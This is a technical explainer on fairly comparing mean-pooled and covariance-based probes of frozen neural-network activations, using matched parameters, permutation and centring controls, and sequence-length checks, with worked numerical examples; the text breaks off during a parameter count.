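# Comparing mean-pooled and covariance-based probes fairly: matched parameters, random features and control tasks

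## What are a mean-pooled linear probe and a covariance-based probe?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activations. Researchers use probes to study what information a network carries and as detectors that take little compute, for example to flag dangerous requests to a chatbot or harmful mutations in a gene. A mean-pooled linear probe averages the activations over a sequence and fits a linear classifier to the average. A covariance-based probe multiplies pairs of activation dimensions at each position, averages the products over the sequence, and fits a linear classifier to those averages. Thomas Dooms, Nicholas Wang and Michael Pearce proposed the covariance-based probe in *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, published in April 2026 by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They reported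 large gains over mean pooling. But the covariance-based probe usually has far more trainable parameters, so a higher score could come from information that averaging the activations discards or from the larger classifier.

### Frozen models, activations and scores

A language model first splits its input into tokens. These are words or pieces of words in a text model, and can be single nucleotides or amino acids in a model of DNA or proteins. Each layer computes a list of d numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. The model's design fixes d, which is typically in the thousands. A sequence of T tokens therefore produces a table X of token activations at each layer, with T rows and d columns.

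The model stays frozen, meaning that training changes only the probe's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes under this condition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked gradients from flowing from the probe back into the model so that measuring the model could not change it.

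The comparison with a thermometer is imperfect because a probe has parameters of its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that a probe's performance depends on the choice of classifier and the dataset used to train it, as well as on the original model and its training data. Researchers often take good performance as a sign that the model's representation is of high quality, or that the information in it is easy to extract, but Belinkov notes that such terms often appear without precise definitions. When two probes score differently on the same activations, the difference must come from what each probe can compute from X and how well it learns to do so.

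A probe with enough parameters can memorize its training examples, so researchers keep some labelled examples out of training and score the probe on those. Held-out accuracy is the share of these examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on a threshold, because the probe outputs a number and researchers must choose how high that number has to be to count as a "yes".

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn positive example will score higher than a randomly drawn negative one. The AUROC is the probability of winning that bet, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in three of the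 four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The accuracy on the same scores is 50% with a threshold of 0.5 and 75% with a threshold of 0.3. The accuracy gap between the two probes is the held-out score of the covariance-based probe minus that of the mean-pooled linear probe, in whichever metric a study uses.

### Why a sequence needs pooling, and why averaging became the default

A linear classifier has one weight for each input number, so it needs the same number of inputs every time, but sequences vary in length. Genes run from hundreds to millions of nucleotides, and according to Goodfire the activations for a single gene can fill gigabytes. Pooling is any rule that reduces a sequence's T activation vectors to a fixed-size summary. Linear probes have needed it from the start. Alain and Bengio found that the first layers of one image model produced a few million features, enough for a single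 probe to take up gigabytes. On another model, they pooled each channel over the height and width of the image.

The simplest rules each return one vector of length d. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. Max pooling takes the largest value that each dimension reaches anywhere in the sequence, which favours signals present in only a few tokens but, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out, makes the result sensitive to outliers. Mean pooling takes the average vector

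μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T,

where xₜ is the activation vector of token t. The mean-pooled linear probe then computes the score w·μ + b, with d weights in w and one bias b. Because the score is linear, it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the weighting. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, accordingly write this probe as the average of a separate score for each token. In that form its main weakness is easy to see: one telling token among a thousand contributes a thousandth of its own score to the total.

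Averaging nonetheless became the usual choice, particularly in genomics. Goodfire describes it as simple, stable and a strong regulariser, meaning that it leaves the classifier little room to overfit. This matters when labels are scarce. For example, a study with one label per human gene can have only about 20,000 examples.

The best direct evidence comes from *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested five frozen DNA models on 52 two-class datasets. Averaging gave a significantly higher AUROC than both max pooling and a special summary token on 35 to 42 of the datasets, depending on the model. The average gain over the summary token ranged from 1.4% to 8.7%. The main classifier was a random forest, which is not linear, but averaging also performed best with regularised logistic regression.

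Results on text are more mixed. EleutherAI, a research group, found that averaging beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, last-token pooling did best at detecting environmental content, and max pooling at detecting social and governance content. None of these comparisons included a second-order summary, so they support averaging only against other rules that return a single vector of length d.

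### The mean, the second moment and the centred covariance

A richer summary than the mean can help when the property being predicted depends on a combination of features. Goodfire gives the example of proteins that bind to RNA only where a particular sequence motif sits inside an unpaired loop. Suppose one activation dimension responds to the motif and another to the loop. In sequence A, the motif is in the loop, so both dimensions are large at the same token, and the protein can bind. In sequence B, the motif is in a paired stem and the loop is elsewhere, so the two dimensions are large at different tokens, and the protein cannot bind. Both sequences contain one motif and one loop, and their averages are identical.

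The second moment separates them. It is the d by d matrix

C = XᵀX / T,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The entry in row i and column j is the product of dimensions i and j at each token, averaged over the tokens. It is large and positive when the two dimensions tend to be large together with the same sign.

The smallest version of the example has two tokens and two dimensions, motif first and loop second. (The values are made up to fit Goodfire's description.)

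| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Mean μ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Diagonal entries of C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Off-diagonal entry of C | 0.5 | 0 |
| Off-diagonal entry of the centred covariance | 0.25 | −0.25 |

A mean-pooled linear probe must give A and B the same score, regardless of its weights or how much data it trains on. A linear classifier on C can separate them with one nonzero weight, on the off-diagonal entry, and a threshold between 0 and 0.5. This example assumes that the model has no third dimension for "motif inside a loop". If an earlier layer had computed that combination and stored it in its own dimension, the average would differ between A and B and the mean-pooled probe would succeed. Language models often combine features this way, since, as Sarfati and colleagues note, the activation at one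 token already contains information about the tokens before it.

The last row of the table shows the centred covariance, which is what statisticians normally mean by a covariance matrix. To obtain it, subtract the mean from every token before multiplying:

centred covariance = [(x₁ − μ)(x₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (x_T − μ)(x_T − μ)ᵀ] / T.

Multiplying out the brackets gives two cross terms, each of which averages to −μμᵀ, and one final term of +μμᵀ. What remains is C − μμᵀ, or, the other way round,

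C = centred covariance + μμᵀ.

In the example, every entry of μμᵀ is 0.25, so the off-diagonal entry of C is 0.25 + 0.25 for A and −0.25 + 0.25 for B. C contains products of the averages as well as information about how dimensions vary together, so a classifier on C can beat a linear classifier on μ merely because the label depends on a product of two averages. That gain would come from a nonlinear function of the mean, not from co-occurrence within tokens.

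Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often real sequences resemble A and B, with similar means but different spreads. They studied text encoders, the models that turn a passage into a single vector for search and similar uses. For two texts, they compute a distance between the means and a distance between the centred covariances, each scaled from 0 to 1, and multiply the covariance distance by one minus the mean distance. The result is high only when averaging hides a real difference. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT, an older general-purpose text model, but 0.029 and 0.018 for two encoders built from BERT by further training. For one of the eight fine-tuned encoders, the average rose instead, from 0.242 before fine-tuning to 0.313 after.

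This helps explain why averaging works so well for search, but it is weaker evidence about probes. Those encoders are trained to pull the vectors of related texts together and push unrelated ones apart, which probably leads them to put the important information into the mean. Many of the models that researchers probe have had no such training. An average over random pairs of texts is also a poor guide to any one label, which may depend on a difference that is small overall.

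### The compressed form: two projections and a readout

A classifier on the whole of C would be unwieldy because, with d = 2,560, the matrix has more than 6.5 million entries, many of them redundant or due to chance. Goodfire therefore reduces the activations to a small number of dimensions before taking any products. The procedure has four steps.

1. Multiply X by a learned matrix L with d rows and k columns. Each token now has k numbers in place of d, and each of these is a weighted sum of its original activations. The number k is the projection width.
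2. Multiply X by a second learned matrix R of the same shape. This gives every token another k numbers, from different weighted sums.
3. At each token, multiply each of the k numbers from L by each of the k numbers from R, and average the products over the sequence. The result is the k by k matrix M = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / T.
4. Lay out the k² entries of M as a single list and apply a linear readout, which gives each entry a weight, adds the results and adds a bias.

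M equals LᵀCR, so this procedure gives the same result as computing C and then compressing it, but without building the large matrix. The projections also mean that the motif and the loop don't each need their own dimension. A feature may be a direction in activation space that spans hundreds of dimensions, and training can align a column of L or R with that direction. In the two-token example, k = 1 is enough. L selects the first dimension, R selects the second, and M is a single number, 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

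*MAPS*, a page by ching-goodfire on Goodfire's sharing site, describes a probe for harmful protein mutations with d = 2,560 and k = 64, so M has 4,096 entries. The probe has 344,450 trainable parameters, whereas a linear classifier on the mean with the same two outputs would have 5,122.

The covariance-based probe's linear readout gives a score that is linear in the entries of M but quadratic in the activations, because each entry is an average of products of activations. The probe therefore averages a quadratic score over the sequence, while the mean-pooled linear probe averages a linear one. Neither probe uses token order, except where the activations already encode position. M also contains no products of one token's activations with another's. A motif at token 5 and a loop at token 6 contribute nothing to the entry that pairs them, unless the model has carried one of the two features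 to the other's token.

The projections L and R can be trained with or without labels. With labels, they can be trained together with the readout, so that the labels determine which products the probe keeps. Without labels, L and R can be trained to reconstruct C as closely as possible from M, and the labels are then used to train only the readout. The choice also affects how hard the probe is to fit. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. This is also true of the readout when L and R are fixed, but not when all three are trained together, and two training runs from different random starting points may then produce different probes.

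### Why "second-order pooling" is the more exact name

Goodfire concedes that "second-order pooling" would arguably be a more precise name than "covariance pooling". M is generally not symmetric, as a covariance matrix would be, because L and R are separate matrices. M is also computed without subtracting the mean, and the developers found that subtracting it gave no improvement.

"Covariance" often refers loosely to an uncentred second moment, as *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote about its own usage. Computer vision used much the same operation years earlier. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (2015) describes multiplying each local feature vector by its own transpose and summing the results over all locations in an image, which it calls both "bilinear pooling" and "second order pooling". *Improved Bilinear Pooling with CNNs* (2017) averages these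 products instead and calls the result a covariance matrix. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* also explains that comparing two images by their pooled matrices amounts to comparing every location in one with every location in the other, using the square of the ordinary dot product. This squared dot product is a second-order polynomial kernel, which lets a linear classifier draw curved boundaries in the original feature space.

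Probes called "covariance" probes now differ in important ways. Sarfati and colleagues use the form set out above, with two projections and no centring. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect when a language model states something it believes to be false. They adapted their covariance probe from an unpublished Goodfire implementation and changed several parts. Their probe joins the activations of six layers, projects them with a single matrix, and subtracts the mean, so it computes a true covariance. It then takes a matrix square root, which dampens the largest values, and extracts 256 learned features from the result. It also passes a separate 64-dimensional projection of the mean to the readout, so its score reflects both the mean and the covariance.

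### What the second moment loses

A covariance-based probe needs the mean as a separate input to tell some sequences apart. If we reverse the sign of every activation in sequence A, its tokens become (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The mean changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, −0.5), so a mean-pooled linear probe can easily separate the two sequences. The second moment stays the same, because the product of two activations doesn't change when both change sign. M therefore stays the same too, whatever L and R are, and a covariance-based probe without a mean branch has to give both sequences the same score.

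If a label depended only on such a reversal, the mean-pooled linear probe could reach an AUROC of 1 while the covariance-based probe stayed at 0.5. Neither probe is a special case of the other, and increasing k does not change this.

C also stays the same if the tokens are shuffled or the sign of any single token reverses. Goodfire factors the activations using the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where V holds the directions, Σ holds their strengths, and U describes how the tokens line up with each direction. U cancels in C, leaving VΣ²Vᵀ / T, so neither change affects C. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (1, 0) give the same C as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), although the first pair has a mean of (1, 0) and the second a mean of zero.

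Sign reversals can arise in some applications. The probe that ching-goodfire describes takes as input the activations for a mutated protein minus those for the original. Reversing the mutation swaps the two proteins, which flips the sign of every difference. The second moment of the differences is therefore the same for a mutation and its reversal, even though one may damage the protein and the other repair it.

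With ordinary activations the problem may be milder. If some dimension has nearly the same nonzero value c at every token of every sequence, its products with the other dimensions average to about c times the mean, so the mean can be read off from that column of C. Appending a constant 1 to every activation vector guarantees such a dimension. Otherwise, whether a model has one, and whether L and R learn to use it, varies. Giving the readout μ alongside M makes the mean available in every case and adds d weights.

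## Why might the covariance-based probe score higher?

Despite their different formulas, both probes average a score over the tokens. The score is linear in the activations for the mean-pooled linear probe and quadratic for the covariance-based probe. Writing the covariance-based probe this way lets us list the possible causes of an accuracy gap and remove them one at a time.

### Both probes average a score for each token

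Sarfati and colleagues arrange the readout's k² weights in a k by k matrix W, so that each entry of M has its weight in the same position in W. The steps after that are ordinary algebra worked out for this report, not taken from a paper.

M is an average over tokens, so consider a single token x. It contributes (lᵢ·x)(rⱼ·x) to the entry in row i and column j, where lᵢ is column i of L and rⱼ is column j of R. Weighting all k² contributions and adding them gives

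Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (lᵢ·x)(rⱼ·x) = xᵀ(L W Rᵀ)x.

Averaging over the sequence then gives

score = b + (x₁ᵀAx₁ + … + x_TᵀAx_T) / T, with A = L W Rᵀ.

The matrix A is d × d and has rank at most k. In the motif-and-loop example, it has one nonzero entry, and the token score is motif times loop. The score is 1 for the first token of sequence A and 0 for every other token in either sequence, so the sequence averages are 0.5 and 0, as before.

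Squaring gives more weight to tokens with large projections. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 tokens have a projection of 1 onto some direction and one token has a projection of 30. That one token contributes about 3% of the sum that a linear probe averages, but 47% of the sum of squares. A covariance-based probe can therefore pick out a single informative token in a long sequence more easily than a linear probe can, provided that the token also has unusually large activations.

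A product of two activations can also be written as a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4.

The token score for any A is likewise a weighted sum of squared projections onto at most 2k directions. So "the motif and the loop occur together" and "the activations are large along motif-plus-loop and small along motif-minus-loop" describe the same fact using different axes. This equivalence is a problem for some of the tests below.

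### Centring and the matrix square root make tokens interact

The identity holds for the probe Goodfire proposed. It fails if a probe transforms the pooled matrix before the linear readout in a way that depends on the whole sequence.

Subtracting the mean is a mild change to the score. The score becomes the average of (xₜ − μ)ᵀA(xₜ − μ), so each token's contribution depends on the other tokens through μ. This equals the average of xₜᵀAxₜ minus μᵀAμ.

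The matrix square root changes more. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. For a centred covariance, each eigenvalue is the variance of the tokens along its eigenvector. The square root keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its square root. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and its square root, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Taking the square root of each entry separately would give a different matrix.

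According to *Why Approximate Matrix Square Root Outperforms Accurate SVD in Global Covariance Pooling?* (2021), an early image-recognition network took the matrix logarithm, the next raised each entry to a power, and later ones took the matrix square root. *Deep CNNs Meet Global Covariance Pooling* (2019) reports that Lin and Maji compared these normalisations in *Improved Bilinear Pooling with CNNs* and found that the square root gave a significant improvement over the rest. One reason to expect this is that a few strong directions otherwise dominate the pooled matrix. Another is that a covariance estimated from few samples tends to exaggerate the largest eigenvalues and understate the smallest, and the square root brings them closer together.

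An exact square root requires an eigendecomposition, which runs slowly on graphics processors. Newton–Schulz iteration avoids it. *Compact Approximation for Polynomial of Covariance Feature* (2019) sets out the procedure for a matrix S that is close enough to the identity matrix I. Start with Y = S and Z = I, then repeat

new Y = ½ Y(3I − ZY),  new Z = ½ (3I − ZY)Z.

Y converges to the square root of S. To ensure convergence, *Towards Faster Training of Global Covariance Pooling Networks* (2017) divides the covariance by its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) before iterating and corrects the scale afterwards. For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the trace is 10, so the iteration starts from 0.9 and 0.1. After rescaling by √10, the results are 3.00 and 0.83 with three steps, and 3.00 and 1.00 with five.

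Small eigenvalues converge slowly to their square roots. If one is a thousandth of the trace, an exact root would multiply it by about 32, but three steps multiply it by only 3.4. The protein-mutation probe that ching-goodfire describes uses three steps. If it scales its matrix as the vision networks do, it reduces the dominance of the largest eigenvalues but leaves the small ones in nearly their original proportions. This may not be a defect, since the approximate root gives better accuracy than the exact one in vision networks. That result also suggests that the standard explanations for the root's success are incomplete.

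Each step uses only multiplication and addition, so Y is a polynomial in the starting matrix, as *Compact Approximation for Polynomial of Covariance Feature* points out. After one step it is 1.5S − 0.5S², and after three steps it has degree 14. If S is a second moment divided by its trace, S² contains products of one token's activations with another's. Unlike an average of separate token scores, the probe's score can therefore depend jointly on a motif at one token and a loop at another, as long as the two token vectors are not perpendicular.

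In ching-goodfire, the probe takes raw differences between the mutated and original protein because their size is informative. The square root then reduces the spread between large and small eigenvalues, which would otherwise make the classifier hard to train. A mean-pooled linear probe on the same raw differences has no comparable normalisation step, so some of the accuracy gap may come from that step. Running the covariance-based probe without the square root would show how much.

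### Four causes of a gap

*MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by ching-goodfire, reports that in an earlier benchmark of the same method, covariance pooling reached an AUROC of 0.9326 and mean pooling reached 0.8820 on identical activations. The page attributes the covariance-based probe's success to a second-order pattern spread across the protein, which averaging discards. That may be right, but other causes could produce the same gap.

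The identity helps to separate them. Let vᵢ be the variance of dimension i over the tokens of a sequence, and cᵢⱼ the centred covariance of dimensions i and j. Since C equals the centred covariance plus μμᵀ, the score of a probe without a square root splits into

score = b + μᵀAμ + Σᵢ Aᵢᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Aᵢⱼcᵢⱼ.

Each of the three terms after the bias corresponds to a possible source of information that could explain the higher score. The number of free weights in A is a fourth possible explanation.

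**Co-occurrence.** The last term depends on which dimensions are high at the same tokens, as in the motif-and-loop case. People usually mean the loss of this information when they say that averaging destroys structure.

**The covariance-based probe may score higher because it uses the mean nonlinearly.** The term μᵀAμ depends only on μ, but a linear classifier on μ cannot compute it. Suppose that all tokens in a sequence have the same two activations, and that the label is "yes" when the activations have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "no" for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear classifier on μ can separate these classes, but the product μ₁μ₂ separates them perfectly. The centred covariance is zero in every sequence because the tokens are identical, so it cannot explain the difference.

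Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, measured how much this helps on one task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the activations of four language models, using WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with 86,800 training prompts. They first averaged the activations over each prompt, so no classifier had access to variation within a prompt. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, in percent. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that are flagged with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

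| Classifier on the mean | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear (products of two dimensions) | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Polynomial up to fifth order | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

Using products of averages changed scores by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. On some models, the polynomial classifier improved accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt, so a small overall gain can include a large gain on a subset. On Qwen, the bilinear classifier beat the linear one by 1.3 points on validation prompts split off from the training data, but scored lower than it on the test set.

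The covariance-based probe might score higher because it applies a nonlinear function to each token before averaging. Its variance term uses squared activations, so it can separate sequences that differ in how unevenly a single feature is spread. If one dimension takes the values 2 and 0 in one sequence and 1 and 1 in another, both means are 1, but the averages of the squares are 2 and 1. Other nonlinear functions can separate these sequences too. A unit that outputs only the amount by which an activation exceeds 1 would average 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. Kramár and colleagues include a probe that passes each token through a small neural network made of such units and averages the outputs. If it matched the covariance-based probe, the gain would come from applying some nonlinear function before averaging, rather than from the second moment in particular. A small network can also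 approximate the product of two activations, so it may capture co-occurrence as well.

**A probe with more weights can fit more labellings of its training data.** This often lowers its score on held-out data, but can raise it when the training and test sets share a shortcut. In the protein task, the share of harmful mutations varies greatly between genes, so a probe that recognises the gene can score well without learning anything about mutations. For this reason, ching-goodfire keeps related proteins on the same side of the split. A flexible probe may also benefit from a wider search over training settings. Changing the activations cannot isolate the effect of this flexibility, so we need to compare probes of matched size.

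### Changing the data to remove one source at a time

We can test the other three causes by altering the pooled matrix and retraining the same probe. The table shows what remains in each version of the matrix.

| Matrix given to the probe | Products of averages | Variance of each dimension | Covariance between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, unaltered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centred covariance | No | Yes | Yes |
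| Diagonal of C | Squares only | Yes | No |
| C after permuting each dimension | Yes | Yes | Only by chance |
| μμᵀ | Yes | No | No |

Centring removes the products of averages only if each sequence's own mean is subtracted. Subtracting a single dataset-wide mean leaves the differences between sequence means, and therefore their products, in place. Goodfire found that centring brought no improvement, but this does not rule out a nonlinear reading of the mean. Ruling that out requires knowing whether centring made the probe worse, and by how much.

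Centring removes the linear information in μ as well as the matrix μμᵀ, so a drop in the probe's score may only show that it relied on the mean. Giving the readout μ as a separate input, both with and without centring, addresses this. Centring can also leave information about the mean behind, because the variance of a dimension can reveal its mean. For example, a feature that is 1 at a fraction p of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). A classifier on the centred covariance can therefore still use the mean nonlinearly.

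The last row of the table tests the same cause by removing the variation within each sequence. Replacing every token with μ turns C into μμᵀ, so a covariance-based probe trained on these sequences can only be a quadratic classifier on the mean. If it scores as high as the original probe, the within-sequence information did not improve the original's score.

**Keeping the diagonal** means training the probe on μ and the average square of each dimension, which adds only d features. If this probe scores as high as the covariance-based one, the products of different dimensions were not needed. The diagonal must come from C, not from the compressed matrix M, because the diagonal entries of M are products of learned projections, and k such products are enough to express any A of rank k. Keeping only M's diagonal therefore shrinks the readout without removing the products of different dimensions.

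**Permuting** breaks up co-occurrence more selectively. Within each sequence, it randomly shuffles the values in each column of X across tokens, independently of the other columns. This changes only which values from different dimensions occur together at a token. Each dimension keeps the same values, so its mean, variance and full distribution of activations stay the same.

In the motif-and-loop example, permuting either sequence A or sequence B puts the motif and loop at the same token half the time and at different tokens the other half, so A and B become indistinguishable. The off-diagonal entry is then 0.5 or 0 with equal probability, and its average is 0.25, the product of the two means.

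In general, shuffling makes each value of dimension i equally likely to end up beside any value of dimension j, so their average product is μᵢμⱼ in expectation. A single permutation leaves some covariance by chance, with a standard deviation of √(vᵢvⱼ / (T − 1)). The corresponding standard deviation of the correlation is about 0.03 for 1,000 tokens and 0.33 for ten. For short sequences, it is cleaner to compute the expected matrix directly instead of shuffling, with Cᵢᵢ on the diagonal and μᵢμⱼ everywhere else. The probe then compresses this matrix with L and R as usual.

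### Why the probe has to be trained again

Permuting the data only at test time is quicker than retraining the probe, but it measures how much the trained probe relies on co-occurrence rather than how much of the task requires it. Suppose that harmful mutations raise both the variance of one dimension and its covariance with another. A probe may learn to use only the covariance. It would then fail on permuted data, even though a probe trained on that data could make the same predictions from the variance.

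Permutation also produces matrices unlike any the probe saw in training. Scores may all shift in the same direction, which lowers accuracy at a fixed threshold even if their ranking stays the same. Retraining the probe and repeating the hyperparameter search avoids both problems. The original and permuted versions also use the same architecture with the same number of weights, so a difference in parameter count can't explain a drop after permutation. This makes the comparison the most informative one in the table for a claim about co-occurrence.

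### The answer depends on the choice of axes

Permutation treats each activation dimension as a unit, but a model may spread a feature over many dimensions. We can describe the motif-and-loop example in new axes, where the first is the sum of the two activations divided by √2 and the second is their difference divided by √2. This rotation preserves all distances and angles, and a covariance-based probe can undo it by changing L and R.

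| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in the new axes | (0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| Diagonal entries of C | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Off-diagonal entry of C | 0 | 0 |

All the information is now on the diagonal, so the diagonal test would show that squares are sufficient, and the two sequences would still be distinguishable after permutation. In the original axes, both tests lead to the opposite conclusion about the same data.

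Whether a trained probe uses co-occurrence depends on which features are meant. Every quadratic score is a sum of squares along suitable directions, so the probe uses no co-occurrence if those directions are chosen as the axes. If the axes are individual activation dimensions, a drop in performance after permutation shows that covariance between those dimensions mattered, but not that two biological or linguistic features occurred together. To test that, the axes should be directions that independent evidence ties to the features, such as those from separate probes for "motif" and "loop". Repeating the test in a few randomly rotated sets of axes would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of axes.

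Centring does not depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the activations rotates μμᵀ and the centred covariance in the same way. The comparison between C and μμᵀ does not depend on the axes either. These two tests can show that variation within the sequence matters, even when it is unclear whether to call that variation co-occurrence.

### Measuring what the second moment adds to the mean

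Comparing μ and C directly can mislead because neither contains all the information in the other, as the sign-reversal example showed. The two probes might both have an AUROC of 0.80 but make different mistakes, so a probe with both inputs could reach 0.90. Or the covariance-based probe might score higher even though it lacks useful information that the mean would add.

A nested comparison avoids this. Append a constant 1 to every activation vector. The second moment of the longer vectors has four blocks:

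[ C  μ ]
[ μᵀ  1 ]

A linear readout of this matrix, the joint probe, can compute w·μ + b and ignore C, so the mean-pooled linear probe is now a special case. The difference in performance between the two probes is the gain from adding second-order information. The best joint probe can't have a higher training loss than the best mean-pooled linear probe, but it can do worse on held-out data, which would be a sign of overfitting.

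In the compressed form, one column of L has to select the constant, leaving k − 1 columns for everything else. Passing μ to the readout separately is often simpler, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do with a compressed version of the mean. A separate input is also safer with a matrix square root, because the root of the enlarged matrix no longer has μ in its last column and the mean-only probe may no longer be a special case.

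A joint probe can also score lower than the mean-pooled probe nested inside it, because training may settle on a poor solution. Oldfield and colleagues address a similar problem in their polynomial classifiers by training in stages. They fit the linear terms first, freeze them, and then fit each higher-order term to improve on the existing score. Stopping after the linear terms gives exactly the linear probe. The same approach here would be to freeze a trained mean-pooled linear probe and train the second-order part on top of it.

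The gain from C over μ still combines all four causes. We can divide it among them by training the joint probe on a series of matrices, each of which adds one ingredient to the one before. The AUROCs below are invented to show the calculation.

| Inputs | AUROC | Gain | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.80 | | |
| μ and μμᵀ | 0.82 | 0.02 | Products of averages, and most of the extra weights |
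| μ and the expected permuted matrix | 0.85 | 0.03 | Variance of each dimension |
| μ and C | 0.90 | 0.05 | Covariance between dimensions |

In this example, 0.05 of the total gain of 0.10 depends on covariance between dimensions, in the chosen axes. The last three probes have equal numbers of weights, so most of the extra freedom to fit is added at the μμᵀ step. When ingredients overlap, the gain assigned to each depends on the order of the steps. For example, if variance and covariance carry the same information, the gain from that information is assigned to whichever is added first.

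### Sequence length as a confound

The covariance-based probe can score higher by using sequence length T rather than the structure it is meant to detect. If harmful mutations are more common in long proteins, or deceptive answers tend to be short, a probe that can estimate T has an advantage. Dividing by T does not remove information about length from the pooled features.

The most visible effect of T is on the rank of C. C is an average of T matrices of rank one, so it has at most T nonzero eigenvalues, and the centred covariance has at most T − 1. *MAPS-ESMC-Probes*, the published collection of the protein-mutation probes, specifies an input of at most 256 positions with 2,560 dimensions each, so at least 2,304 of the eigenvalues of C are zero. For a protein shorter than 256 residues, the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the protein's length.

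A linear readout of C can't count nonzero eigenvalues, but a matrix square root can make the count readable. Suppose a sequence has T tokens, and their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. C then has T nonzero eigenvalues, each equal to 1/T, so they add up to 1 for any T. After an exact square root, each is 1/√T and they add up to √T. A linear readout can compute this sum by adding the diagonal entries, which gives 2 for four tokens and 10 for a hundred.

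The mean also carries information about sequence length. When tokens vary independently around a common average, the mean of a longer sequence tends to lie closer to that average. If the common average is zero and the variances of the dimensions add up to 100, the squared norm of μ will be about 10 for ten tokens and 1 for a hundred. A quadratic classifier on the mean can use this difference, but a linear one can't. Sequence length also affects the centred covariance, because dividing by T shrinks it on average by a factor of (T − 1)/T, which is one half for two tokens and 0.99 for a hundred. Dividing by T − 1 corrects this and should be part of any centring test on short sequences. Real tokens are not independent, so the size of these effects has to be measured.

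The mean-pooled linear probe can also estimate sequence length if every sequence starts with the same marker token and that token has large activations, because the token's share of the average is proportional to 1/T. The token's squared activations stand out more clearly in C, though.

A different problem arises when test sequences are much longer than training sequences. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks, but 99.13% of attacks placed within very long stretches of code. A probe that learns which tokens to emphasise missed 87.88% of the long attacks, but only 1.34% when its training included long prompts. They did not test a covariance-based probe. By the identity, it would also average its token scores, so the attack would be diluted unless its tokens had exceptionally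 large activations.

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, analyse this dilution mathematically. They bound how often a small change to the input can noticeably change the pooled output of a simplified one-layer model. Averaging contributes a factor of 1/√T to the bound, while using the last token contributes a factor of 1. This upper bound doesn't predict accuracy, and other parts of it grow with T. A similar calculation for C gives the same 1/√T factor, multiplied by about twice the length of the largest token vector, so second-order pooling doesn't avoid dilution in general.

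The simplest check on length is to train a classifier on T alone. If it performs at chance, length by itself probably doesn't explain the higher score, though it could still matter in combination with other features. If it does better than chance, one can balance the classes by length, add T as an input to both probes, or compare the probes within narrow ranges of length. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and the number of messages when assembling their training data. Cropping every sequence to the same length also works, but may remove the part that determines the label.

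The protein data allow a stricter check because all mutations in the same protein have the same sequence length. Among 161 proteins with at least 20 test mutations and both labels, ching-goodfire finds a median within-protein AUROC of 0.9659. Length cannot explain how the probe ranks mutations within a protein. Testing whether length contributes to the gap between the two probes would require the same within-protein scores for the mean-pooled linear probe.

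## How are parameter counts matched, and what stays unequal?

Researchers can use parameter matching, giving the two probes about the same number of trainable parameters, to find out how much of the accuracy gap comes from the covariance-based probe's extra weights. There are several ways to do this, and each suits a different question. Unless a source is named, the counts below are calculated from the probes' formulas.

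### Where the extra parameters are

In the protein-mutation probe that ching-goodfire describes, with d = 2,560 and k = 64, the projections L and R account for 2 × 2,560 × 64 = 327,680 of the 344,450 trainable parameters, or 95%. The other 16,770 belong to what ching-goodfire calls a factored linear head, with a width of 128. That number fits a head that computes 128 features from M, each with two vectors of 64 weights and a bias, and combines them into two outputs:

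2 × 64 × 128 + 128 + 2 × 128 + 2 = 16,770.

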